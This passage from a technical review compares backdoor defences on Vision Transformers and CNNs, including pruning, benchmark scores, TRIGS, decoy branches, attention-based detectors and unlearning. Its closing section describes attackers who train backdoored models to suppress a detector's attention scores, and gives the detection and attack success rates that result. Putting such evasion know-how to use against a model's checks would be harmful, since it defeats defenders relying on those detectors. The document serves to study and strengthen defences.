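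Large datasets are difficult for defences on both architectures, so poor separation on ImageNet is evidence of this effect only if a CNN does better in the same test. The 2025 *SoK* found that only Metasift combined a low ASR with high clean accuracy on ImageNet, on the three CNNs as well as the ViT. The other methods either left the backdoor active or severely reduced clean accuracy.

Scale-Up, the method most similar to STRIP in that comparison, multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Even on CIFAR-100, the average ASR after Scale-Up was 62.4% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 78.0% at 5%. These averages combine the four architectures and several attacks, so they show a general weakness of the method rather than a failure specific to Transformers.

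### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning is easier to run on a ViT than CLP or BNP because it only requires units with measurable activity. Yuan and colleagues pruned neurons in the fully connected layers of a DeiT-T backdoored with BadViT. The ASR fell as they removed more neurons but stayed above 85% until they had removed 90%, by which point clean accuracy had dropped sharply. Fine-tuning the model at the best pruning level didn't remove the backdoor either.

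BadViT may not rely on the dormant neurons that the method looks for. Its trigger attracts attention even in a clean model, so part of the attack uses mechanisms that the model also needs for ordinary images. Pruning the fully connected layers also does not change the attention matrices. Both are plausible reasons for the failure, but neither has been separated from the effect of an unusually strong trigger. Separating them would require pruning a DeiT-T poisoned with a plain white square and a ResNet poisoned with an optimised trigger.

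Fine-Pruning also fails on CNNs often enough to make such a control necessary. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* used it as a baseline on ResNet18, where its results varied widely by dataset and attack. Against BadNets, it lowered the ASR to 1.9% on CIFAR-10 but only to 56.8% on CIFAR-100. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 50.4%.

The poisoning rate makes comparisons harder still. *BackdoorBench* tested a CNN on CIFAR-10 and found that the ASR remaining after Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse's repair and two other fine-tuning methods first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. To explain this, it gives the example of a clean-label attack. At 5% poisoning, the network correctly classified 99% of the clean images reserved for fine-tuning, so training on them changed little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed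 its neurons' activations much more.

Raising the poisoning rate after an attack fails on a ViT may also make the backdoor easier to remove. Comparing the result with a CNN poisoned at the original rate would then make the defence look more effective on the ViT than it is.

### Benchmark scores on both architectures

The 2025 *SoK* offers the broadest comparison. In more than 3,000 experiments, it tested defences on ResNet18, VGG19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-Base/16, against five attacks and on three datasets. The ViT's rank among the four architectures changed with the dataset.

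On MNIST, many defences kept clean accuracy high on the CNNs but lowered it considerably on the ViT. On CIFAR-100, many defences again worked worst on the ViT. For example, Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part, lowered the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the ViT. On ImageNet, however, Metasift on the ViT gave the best result of all, with an ASR near zero and high clean accuracy.

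The results for MNIST and CIFAR-100 are the best evidence that CNN defences lose some of their effect on ViTs. But the 2025 SoK ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and most of the defences come from research on CNNs. A ViT may need a different learning rate or pruning threshold, and BackdoorBench found that pruning methods are very sensitive to such settings even on the CNN it used to test them. The 2025 SoK therefore shows how well the defences work as published, but not how well they could work after equal tuning on both architectures.

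Some differences may also be due to chance. In ten repeats of one BadNets experiment on ResNet18 in the review, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences.

The dataset can matter more than the architecture. Metasift selects trustworthy training images before the final model is trained, so it makes sense that it succeeded on ImageNet across all four networks. But on CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy after Metasift was 12.6% even when the training data contained no poison, compared with about 71% on ImageNet.

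The 2025 journal version of *BackdoorBench*, in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, includes ViT-Base/16 in its benchmark. However, its overview of defences uses PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 5%, and its analysis of architectures compares attack success rates on three CNNs. The main discussion therefore doesn't support the claim that defences do worse on ViTs. The full scores are in a supplement and an online leaderboard, and anyone who uses the leaderboard to test that claim has to match the cases carefully.

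One reason is the benchmark's summary score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

The falls in ASR and clean accuracy are both fractions between 0 and 1. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5, and one that lowers the ASR from 100% to 0% without reducing clean accuracy scores 1.

The score depends on how strong the attack was before the defence. For example, WaNet's ASR in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment was 94.5% on ResNet18 but only 27.4% on DeiT-T. A perfect defence would therefore score 0.97 on ResNet18 but only 0.64 on DeiT-T, because the attack on DeiT-T was weaker. A fair comparison would either start from similar ASRs or use the ASR and clean accuracy measured after the defence.

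A comparison between networks must also use the same defences on each. Twelve attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four datasets and four networks would give 15,360 combinations, but *BackdoorBench* reports 11,492. Neither ViT-Base/16 nor ConvNeXt, one of the benchmark's CNNs, uses batch normalisation. If ANP, EP and BNP could not run on these two networks, that would account for 1,440 of the 3,868 missing combinations. An average over all available defences would then cover different methods on different networks.

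How well a defence works also depends on the trigger. On PreAct-ResNet18, most defences removed BadNets easily, but the blended trigger was difficult to remove on all four datasets. Much of the evidence on ViTs concerns small local triggers, so defences may do well there partly because these attacks are easy to defend against.

### TRIGS

TRIGS, another model-level detector, starts with a random image for each class and adjusts the pixels to make the class's score as low as possible, then does the same to make it as high as possible. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is an easy way to lower an ordinary class's score, so traces of the trigger can appear in these images. A second network learns from example models to distinguish images produced from clean models from those produced from backdoored ones.

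The method needs only the scores and their gradients, so it works on both architectures. Hussein and colleagues compared it with two older detectors, Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) and k-Arm. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

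| Detector | VGG, CIFAR-10 | Small ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | ViT-Base/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULP | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| k-Arm | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| TRIGS, all images | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| TRIGS, pixel statistics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The older detectors did poorly on the ViTs, but k-Arm was no better than guessing on the VGG networks either. Hussein and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the much better results that ULP's developers had reported for CNNs, so these figures don't show that ULP and k-Arm work on CNNs but fail on ViTs.

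The version of TRIGS that reduces the images to a few statistics at each pixel lost much of its advantage on the ViTs. The random trigger positions probably aren't the reason, because Hussein and colleagues also used them in a test on small ResNets and got excellent results. But the ViTs also had 1,000 classes instead of 10 or 200, and were all fine-tuned from one checkpoint for a single epoch. Any of these differences could have made the backdoors harder to find. Results from the Trojan Detection Challenge don't isolate the effect of architecture either, because its ViTs and CNNs had different tasks.

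An AUC of 0.94 is still a strong result for a ViT detector, but the detector was trained on 1,000 models derived from the same checkpoint as the 200 test models. This setup is generous because a defender who finds an unfamiliar ViT online may have no such collection. When Hussein and colleagues trained the detector on ResNets and tested it on VGG networks, the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9. Training on CNNs and testing on ViTs would be a harder and more informative version of the same experiment.

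### A decoy branch during training

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) shows how a defence with a convolutional design can be applied to a ViT. It assumes the defender controls the training but has only a poisoned dataset. The defender adds a small branch parallel to the main network and discards it after training. All triggered images share one simple pattern, so a small network can learn the backdoor quickly, while ordinary classes require more capacity.

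During training, the model combines the predictions of the two branches. If the main branch has entropy E₁ and the decoy has entropy E₂, the main branch's weight is

E₁ / (E₁ + E₂)

With E₁ = 1.5 and E₂ = 0.5, the main branch gets a weight of 0.75. Giving more weight to the less certain branch makes the main branch learn clean images that the decoy has already learned. Otherwise the model would lose that knowledge when the defender removed the decoy. Other loss terms push the two branches towards different features and predictions and encourage the decoy to keep the backdoor.

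For CNNs, the decoy consists of convolutions with batch normalisation and a simple form of spatial attention. For ViTs, it consists of six Transformer blocks, half as many as in the main network. The general idea therefore carries over to ViTs, but with different components. The experiments used pretrained ViTs of three sizes, fine-tuned on ImageNet with BadNets poisoning.

| Network | Poisoning rate | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with defence |
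|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 10% | 97.9% | 0.8% | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | 10% | 98.1% | 0.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 97.3% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 97.0% | 1.3% | 81.9% | 81.8% |

The defence nearly eliminated the backdoor on all three ViTs with little downside. In a related test on a pretrained VGG16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.01%. The method thus works on both architectures for a small fixed trigger.

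On ViT-B/16, the size of the decoy made little difference. A one-block decoy lowered the ASR to 2.7%, and decoys of three or more blocks lowered it below 0.1%. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning, in which the main network has already learned the clean task and only the backdoor is new. The trigger's simplicity may explain the result equally well, because decoys of all sizes also removed BadNets from a CNN trained from scratch.

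On that CNN, a decoy with two convolutional blocks lowered WaNet's ASR to 1.3%, but a decoy with one or three blocks left it above 80%. The ViT experiments tested only BadNets and no competing defences, so they don't show whether the decoy works against a warping trigger such as WaNet's on a ViT, or how it compares with other defences there.

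## Detectors that use image squares and attention

A smaller group of defences uses the grid of squares and the attention weights, which distinguish a ViT from a CNN. Most are input-level detectors, so unlike Neural Cleanse or the weight-only detector, they can't expose a backdoor until someone submits a triggered image.

### Covering the most influential region

If a trigger determines the prediction, a method that explains the prediction should highlight the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues based a defence on this idea. The defender computes a heatmap of how strongly each part of the image influences the prediction, smooths it over a small window, covers the region with the highest value and classifies the image again. If the covered region contains the trigger, the model should now predict the true class. The defence needs no clean images, and it corrects the prediction instead of flagging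 the image.

They tested it on hidden-trigger backdoors in frozen backbones, with a trigger of 30 by 30 pixels.

| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
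| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |

Blocking removed most of the backdoor's effect on ViT-Base but none of it on ResNet50, where the ASR rose slightly. A block that misses the trigger can raise the ASR by covering part of the real object, which leaves less evidence for the true class. The three ordinary CNNs also lost 10 to 13 points of clean accuracy, compared with 2 points for ViT-Base.

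Subramanya and colleagues conclude that highlighting the trigger is an inherent property of Transformers. But they changed the explanation method along with the network, using Grad-CAM for the CNNs and a variant of attention rollout that includes gradients for the Transformers. Grad-CAM normally works from a CNN's last feature map, which in ResNet50 has 7 by 7 locations, each corresponding to 32 by 32 pixels. ViT-Base uses a 14 by 14 grid of squares, so its heatmap is finer. The failure to highlight the trigger on ResNet50 may therefore come from Grad-CAM rather than the network.

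PatchConv, the CNN that ends in an attention block, partly supports this suspicion because blocking worked about as well on it as on ViT-Base. Having attention weights may matter more than the model being a Transformer. Subramanya and colleagues also note that earlier defences located triggers in CNNs in BadNets attacks where the trigger was visible in the training images. A fairer test would use one method for both architectures, such as sliding a grey block across the image and recording how the prediction changes.

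The defender doesn't need to know the exact size of the trigger. Blocks from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels all lowered the ASR, and the 30 by 30 block that matched the trigger lowered it most. WaNet's trigger has no single place to cover. Blocking lowered ViT-Base's ASR only from 41.8% to 36.0%, and a block at a random position lowered it to 39.6%.

Subramanya and colleagues also tried blocking during training, so that the model would learn not to rely on one small region. Covering the most influential region of the training images lowered ViT-Base's final ASR to 12.6%. Dropping that region's tokens instead lowered it to 8.0%, and accuracy on the source classes after blocking was 82.7%, compared with 73.2% under ordinary training. This accuracy comparison is doubtful because the token-dropping result probably comes from fewer than ten class pairs, perhaps with easier classes. ImageNet has 50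 validation images per class, so an average over ten pairs must be a multiple of 0.2 points, but the token-dropping model's accuracy before blocking is given as 88.33%.

Li (2024) later tested attention-guided blocking as a baseline in *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, with less favourable results. Li moved these results to an appendix because the attack success rate stayed high.

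### Dropping and shuffling squares

Doan and colleagues alter the whole image many times instead of looking for the trigger. PatchDrop removes random squares, and PatchShuffle rearranges all of them. The squares needn't match the ViT's grid. Like STRIP, the method then checks how stable the prediction is, but it counts how often the predicted class changes, whereas STRIP measures entropy.

For each image, the defender runs T trials of both operations. Let F_d be the number of trials in which dropping squares changes the predicted class, and F_s the number in which shuffling them does. The detector flags the image if

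F_d > k_d or F_s < k_s

A prediction that changes often under PatchDrop is suspicious, because a patch trigger stops working when it is removed, while a ViT usually still recognises a clean photograph with a few squares missing. A prediction that rarely changes under PatchShuffle is also suspicious, because a blended trigger covers the whole image and survives shuffling, while a clean photograph becomes hard to recognise. Doan and colleagues set the thresholds using fewer than 1,000 clean images, with k_d at the 90th percentile of F_d and k_s at the 10th percentile of F_s.

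Suppose PatchDrop removes 6 of 64 squares and the trigger fills one of them. Each trial then has a 9% chance of removing the trigger, and 20 trials have an 86% chance of removing it at least once. If clean images almost never change class, so that k_d is 0, the detector catches about 86% of triggered images.

The table gives the true and false positive rates in percent. ReFool is a blended attack that adds a faint reflection to the image.

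| Attack and dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 0.5 | 91.9 / 3.8 | 88.1 / 37.1 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 90.0 / 12.3 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.9 / 1.2 | 93.6 / 2.3 | 20.2 / 19.3 | 93.8 / 10.0 | 93.9 / 7.1 |
| BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | 95.8 / 35.3 | 95.8 / 35.3 | 81.3 / 79.5 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.6 / 57.4 |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 16.8 | 66.8 / 18.5 | 18.0 / 17.2 | 48.9 / 10.7 | 79.1 / 33.1 |
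| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1 / 4.4 | 83.6 / 6.4 | 80.0 / 1.5 | 80.2 / 3.4 | 83.3 / 7.9 |
| ReFool, Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 / 12.3 | 85.3 / 15.0 | 69.9 / 2.9 | 12.0 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 1.1 |

With BadNets, the detector catches about as many triggered images on ResNet18 and BiT as on the ViTs, but it flags fewer clean images on the ViTs. With ReFool, its advantage on the ViTs is very large on Tiny ImageNet and almost absent on GTSRB.

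Doan and colleagues write that the method wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on ViTs, but their table shows a rate of about 35% for Tiny ImageNet. That is also more than the thresholds should allow. Each threshold should flag at most 10% of clean images that resemble the calibration images, so both together should flag at most 20%. Either the thresholds didn't suit the test images or the experiment used different thresholds.

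The same tests can clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 50 epochs, used it to flag training images, removed those images and trained again. Because they had no clean images for calibration, they chose the most sensitive thresholds. For a patch trigger on Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell to about 0.5% on both ViT and ResNet18. The filter also discarded many clean images, which reduced clean accuracy by 1.0% on ViT, 5.7% on ResNet18 and 10.7% on BiT. False positives therefore did less damage to the ViT, at least for a patch trigger.

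*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested PatchDrop and PatchShuffle on CLIP models poisoned with the BadCLIP attack of Liang and colleagues. With a ViT image encoder, the true positive rate was 83.0% and the false positive rate was 26.8%. With a ResNet50, the rates were 63.1% and 31.8%. This fits the claim that the method suits ViTs better, though it was far from reliable on either architecture.

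### Conflicting tests on BadViT

Yuan and colleagues tested PatchDrop on 500 clean ImageNet images and 500 carrying the trigger from BadViT, their own attack, which optimises the trigger to attract attention. With 1% of the squares dropped and 100 trials, they report a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 99.6% each.

A true negative rate is normally the share of clean images that a detector does not flag. By that definition, PatchDrop was almost perfect. But Yuan and colleagues interpret its rate as the share of clean images that it flagged, and conclude that the method fails. The confusion may come from Doan and colleagues, who define the term the usual way in their text but the opposite way in a figure caption.

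The pessimistic reading fits the numbers better. On a 14 by 14 grid, dropping 1% of the squares removes about two of 196. BadViT's trigger fills one square, so each trial has about a 1% chance of removing it, and 100 trials remove it at least once for only 64% of images, which can't explain a detection rate of 99.6%. The two reported rates also stay close together in all twelve settings, and both fall below 18% when PatchDrop removes a tenth of the squares. A detector that couldn't tell the two kinds of image apart would produce this pattern.

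The pessimistic reading also has a problem, because a threshold at the 90th percentile shouldn't flag nearly every clean image, though Yuan and colleagues may have set the threshold differently. *DetectViT*, from Huang's group, reports a clearer result. The group poisoned a DeiT-T with BadViT and fine-tuned it on Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 photographs. On this model, PatchDrop and PatchShuffle together caught 90.6% of triggered images and flagged 18.4% of clean ones. The method can evidently detect BadViT in some settings, but with many false alarms.

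### Comparing the attention heads

DetectViT directly examines how the CLS token in each head distributes its attention weights among the image tokens. In a clean image, different heads should attend to different places but concentrate their attention to a similar degree. According to *DetectViT*, a patch trigger makes all the heads attend to one place, while a blended trigger makes some heads attend very broadly and others very narrowly.

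The detector computes one score for each pattern. If aₕ is the list of attention weights in head h, rescaled to add up to 1, the consistency score of a layer is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of heads:

aₕ·a_g / (‖aₕ‖·‖a_g‖)

The other score is the variance across heads of the attention entropy, −Σᵢ aₕᵢ·log aₕᵢ. This entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention. For both scores, the detector uses the highest value across all layers.

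In an example layer with two heads and four image tokens, the two lists for the clean image in the table have a dot product of 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.16. Each list has a squared length of 0.52, so their cosine similarity is 0.16/0.52 = 0.31.

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Cosine similarity | Entropies | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0 |
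| Patch trigger on token 4 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0 |
| Blended trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.39, 0.17 | 0.37 |

To set the thresholds, the defender computes both scores for 64 or 128 clean images, which can come from any convenient dataset. Each threshold is the mean of that score plus three standard deviations. For example, if consistency averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, its threshold is 0.70. If entropy variance averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, its threshold is 0.17. The detector flags an image when either score exceeds its threshold, so it would flag both triggered images in the table but not the clean one.

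*DetectViT* compares the method with several others on four attacks designed for ViTs or models that use them. The table gives true and false positive rates in percent.

| Attack | Model | PatchDrop and PatchShuffle | BackdoorIDS | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | 90.6 / 18.4 | 80.8 / 9.7 | 100 / 1.6 |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | 87.6 / 21.4 | 5.0 / 10.8 | 90.8 / 5.9 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ViT-B/32 | 87.0 / 26.8 | 93.2 / 16.9 | 100 / 0.17 |
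| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | Not tested | 96.0 / 16.0 | 96.0 / 3.0 |

DetectViT is better on almost every measure and is also fast, taking about 0.02 seconds per image. It needs one pass through the model because the model computes the attention weights anyway. On five other attacks, including a clean-label attack and one whose trigger changes only low image frequencies, it caught 93% to 99% of triggered images and flagged 0.6% to 7.1% of clean ones.

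The consistency score alone caught every BadViT and BadCLIP image but no BadVision image, while the entropy variance alone caught 96% of BadVision images. The scores don't divide strictly by trigger type, however. The variance also caught 80% of BadViT images and accounted for nearly all detections of DRUPE, an attack that uses a patch trigger but is designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network.

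Attention heads agree more on clean images than the explanation suggests. In the layer where average consistency peaked, clean images scored 0.84 in the BadViT model and 0.93 in the TrojViT model, while triggered images scored 1.00 and 0.98. Clean ViTs often have attention sinks in uniform backgrounds, which could draw several heads to the same place. The narrower gap for TrojViT fits its higher false positive rate.

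### Sensitivity to the calibration images

If a score follows a normal distribution, only 0.135% of clean images lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and two scores together should flag at most 0.27%. Three of the four false positive rates in the table are far higher, mainly because the calibration images have different scores from the images the model later receives. The shape of the distribution matters less. When *DetectViT* measured the clean test images around their own mean, between 99.1% and 99.8% fell within three standard deviations, close to the 99.7% expected under a normal distribution.

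The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on the calibration set. On BadCLIP, it was 0.17% with 128 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but 8.52% with 128 pictures of food. The median over seven sources was 6.3%, so the headline figure reflects a favorable choice of calibration set. The true positive rate hardly changed. A defender who has clean images from the application could calibrate on those, which should bring the false positive rate closer to the theoretical one.

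DetectViT also has limits that better calibration can't remove. It needs a CLS token, so in its present form it can't examine Swin or a CNN. It can't detect attacks that use unusual but natural images as the trigger. None of the nine attacks it was tested on warps the image. A warp that the network can detect within individual tokens, as WaNet's apparently is, may barely change how the heads distribute attention.

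### False alarms when triggers are rare

In the tests of *DetectViT*, 5% of the images carried a trigger. The BadCLIP test set had 2,500 triggered and 47,500 clean images. With a false positive rate of 0.17%, the detector raised about 81 false alarms and 2,500 true ones, so 97% of its alarms were correct.

In use, triggered images would probably be much rarer. If a share p of the images carries the trigger, the share of alarms that are correct is

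p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose one image in a thousand carries a trigger and the detector catches all of them. Among 100,000 images, it raises 100 true alarms and, at a false positive rate of 0.17%, about 170 false ones. Only 37% of the alarms are correct. At the median rate of 6.3%, there are more than 6,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

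For most alarms to be correct at this frequency, the false positive rate must be below about 0.1%. A three-sigma threshold doesn't achieve that even in theory, since it flags 0.135% of clean images for each score.

A large number of alarms can still expose the attack. The model assigns all successfully triggered images to one target class, while false alarms should spread over many classes. If 6,300 false alarms were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, each class would have about six, so a class with more than 100 would stand out. This helps a defender who can wait and look at the alarms together, but not a car that has to decide at once whether to trust its reading of a stop sign.

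### Masking an image step by step

BackdoorIDS does not need calibration images. Huang and colleagues divide the image into 16 by 16 squares, cover them one after another in random order, and record the encoder's output vector at each step until they have covered three quarters of the image. For a clean image, the output should change gradually. For a triggered image, it should barely change while the trigger still works, then jump once the mask disables the trigger.

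To find the jump, the method multiplies the average cosine distance among the first five vectors by a factor s and uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together. The method flags the image if the vectors form more than one group. Suppose s is 50. For a triggered image, the first five vectors might differ by 0.002 on average, which gives a radius of 0.1, and a later jump of 0.4 splits the vectors into two groups. For a clean image, an average difference of 0.01 gives a radius of 0.5, and all the vectors stay in one group.

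In the original tests, BackdoorIDS caught 82.75% to 97.00% of triggered images on five poisoned models, but it also flagged 17.38% to 28.38% of clean ones. When every flagged clean image is counted as an error, accuracy on a CLIP model with a ViT fell from 61.4% to 46.9%. If one image in a thousand were triggered, over 99% of the alarms would be false.

The method worked about equally well on both architectures. For BadCLIP, it caught 95.8% of triggered images with a ViT encoder and 93.1% with a ResNet50. It also caught 95.8% on a ResNet18 poisoned with BadEncoder. Huang and colleagues attribute the jump in the model's output to attention moving from the trigger back to the rest of the image, but an ordinary ResNet18 has no attention layers. The detector measures how abruptly the output changes, and abrupt changes evidently occur in CNNs as well.

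The default settings favour catching triggers over avoiding false alarms. With larger squares, in an 8 by 8 grid, the false positive rate on the CLIP ViT fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, and the true positive rate fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. The order of masking the squares hardly mattered. The factor s has to be chosen more carefully, because Huang and colleagues used 50 for the large pretrained models and 5 for the small ResNets.

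Heavy JPEG compression is a more serious problem, because BackdoorIDS could no longer detect triggered images on the CLIP ViT below a quality setting of 40. The failure is harmless if the compression also disabled the trigger, as apparently happened with BadEncoder, but Huang and colleagues don't show that this happened with CLIP.

BackdoorIDS also can't detect a backdoor outside the encoder. TrojViT alters the classification head, and BackdoorIDS caught only 5% of its triggered images. DetectViT caught 90.8% because TrojViT's optimised trigger attracts attention even though the encoder is clean.

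### Unlearning suspicious images during fine-tuning

A defender who controls the fine-tuning can try to stop the model from learning the backdoor. Li proposes interleaved ensemble unlearning, which uses a small ViT to protect a larger one. Like the decoy branch, it relies on a small network learning the trigger more easily than the real task.

The small network has only one Transformer layer. The defender first fine-tunes it on all the data, including the poisoned images, and then freezes it. While fine-tuning the main ViT, the defender also runs each image through the small network. If the small network's highest class probability is below 0.95, the main ViT trains on the image normally. Otherwise, the defender sets the image aside. Whenever a full batch has been set aside, the defender uses it for a training step that raises the main ViT's loss on those images and their labels.

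Li tested this on a small ViT with eleven attacks. The averages are:

| Dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.8% | 1.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| GTSRB | 99.5% | 12.0% | 95.2% | 84.9% |

Most of the remaining ASR on GTSRB comes from ISSBA, which still succeeded on every image. Without it, the average would be 3.2%. The loss of clean accuracy is spread across more attacks. Li explains that traffic signs are so easy to classify that even the small network becomes confident about clean ones, and the main ViT then unlearns them. Separate settings for GTSRB didn't solve this.

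WaNet was also difficult to defend against. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered its ASR from 72.8% to 26.0%. Li attributes the difficulty to the weakness of the attack, since a trigger that is hard to learn doesn't make the small network confident.

False positives cause harm here during training. At a poisoning rate of 2% with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the small network missed 24.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly selected 9.2% of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000, it would therefore select about 750 poisoned and 4,500 clean images, or six clean images for every poisoned one. The ASR was only 1.3%, but clean accuracy was 88.3%, ten points lower than at a poisoning rate of 10%.

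The guard's size also matters. On CIFAR-10 poisoned with BadNets, adding a second layer to the guard lowered the main ViT's clean accuracy from 98.2% to 56.1%, because the larger guard classified many more clean images with high confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.99 brought accuracy back up to 97.7%.

The defence also works when the main network is a CNN, though it leaves somewhat more of the backdoor in place. With the same one-layer ViT as the guard, the ASR under BadNets after the defence was 7.2% for ResNet18 and 8.4% for VGG-11, compared with 0.9% for the ViT.

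### Attackers who know the defence

These results can change when an attacker prepares for the defence. Later attacks on ViTs, such as Megatron and PASTA, weaken defences that rely on attention. Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS against image noise and compression, but not against an attacker who trains the model to evade it.

*DetectViT* includes a test in which the attacker knows the two scores and adds a penalty for high values to the training objective. In the table, clean performance means accuracy for the first two attacks and a caption-quality score for BadVision.

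| Attack | Score the attacker penalises | True positive rate | ASR | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | None | 100% | 100% | 83.0 |
| BadViT | Consistency | 100% | 99.8% | 81.7 |
| BadViT | Both | 100% | 100% | 40.7 |
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 99.99% | 61.4 |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100% | 99.96% | 61.1 |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.3% | 14.9% | 61.4 |
| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% | 85.4 |
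| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 85.2 |
| BadVision | Both | 0% | 11% | 83.0 |

*DetectViT* concludes that the two scores are "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in ViTs, which an attacker can't suppress without destroying the attack. The BadViT results agree. Penalising the consistency score raised the entropy variance, so the detector still caught every image. Penalising both scores ruined the model's clean accuracy and still didn't hide the trigger.

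BadVision contradicts the claim. With the entropy variance penalised, the detector caught none of the 100 triggered images, and 35 of them still produced the attacker's caption. Clean performance was almost unchanged. Without the penalty, the attack was more reliable, but the detector missed only four triggered images, so at most four could succeed unnoticed.

BadCLIP's results support the same conclusion. Its ASR of 14.9% is low by the standards of the literature, but the detector caught only 0.3% of triggered images. If attempts are independent, an attacker who submits ten different images would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. With the BadVision model, which has an ASR of 35%, the chance would be almost 99%.

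TrojViT, the fourth attack, used the same trigger with and without the penalties and gave identical results. This is weak evidence about evasion, because the penalties acted on the encoder, which TrojViT doesn't change.

The experiment also reports only one result for each choice of penalty. A weaker penalty might reduce the ASR less and still keep the scores below their thresholds. Plotting the ASR against the detection rate for a range of penalties would show how much ASR an attacker has to give up to avoid detection.
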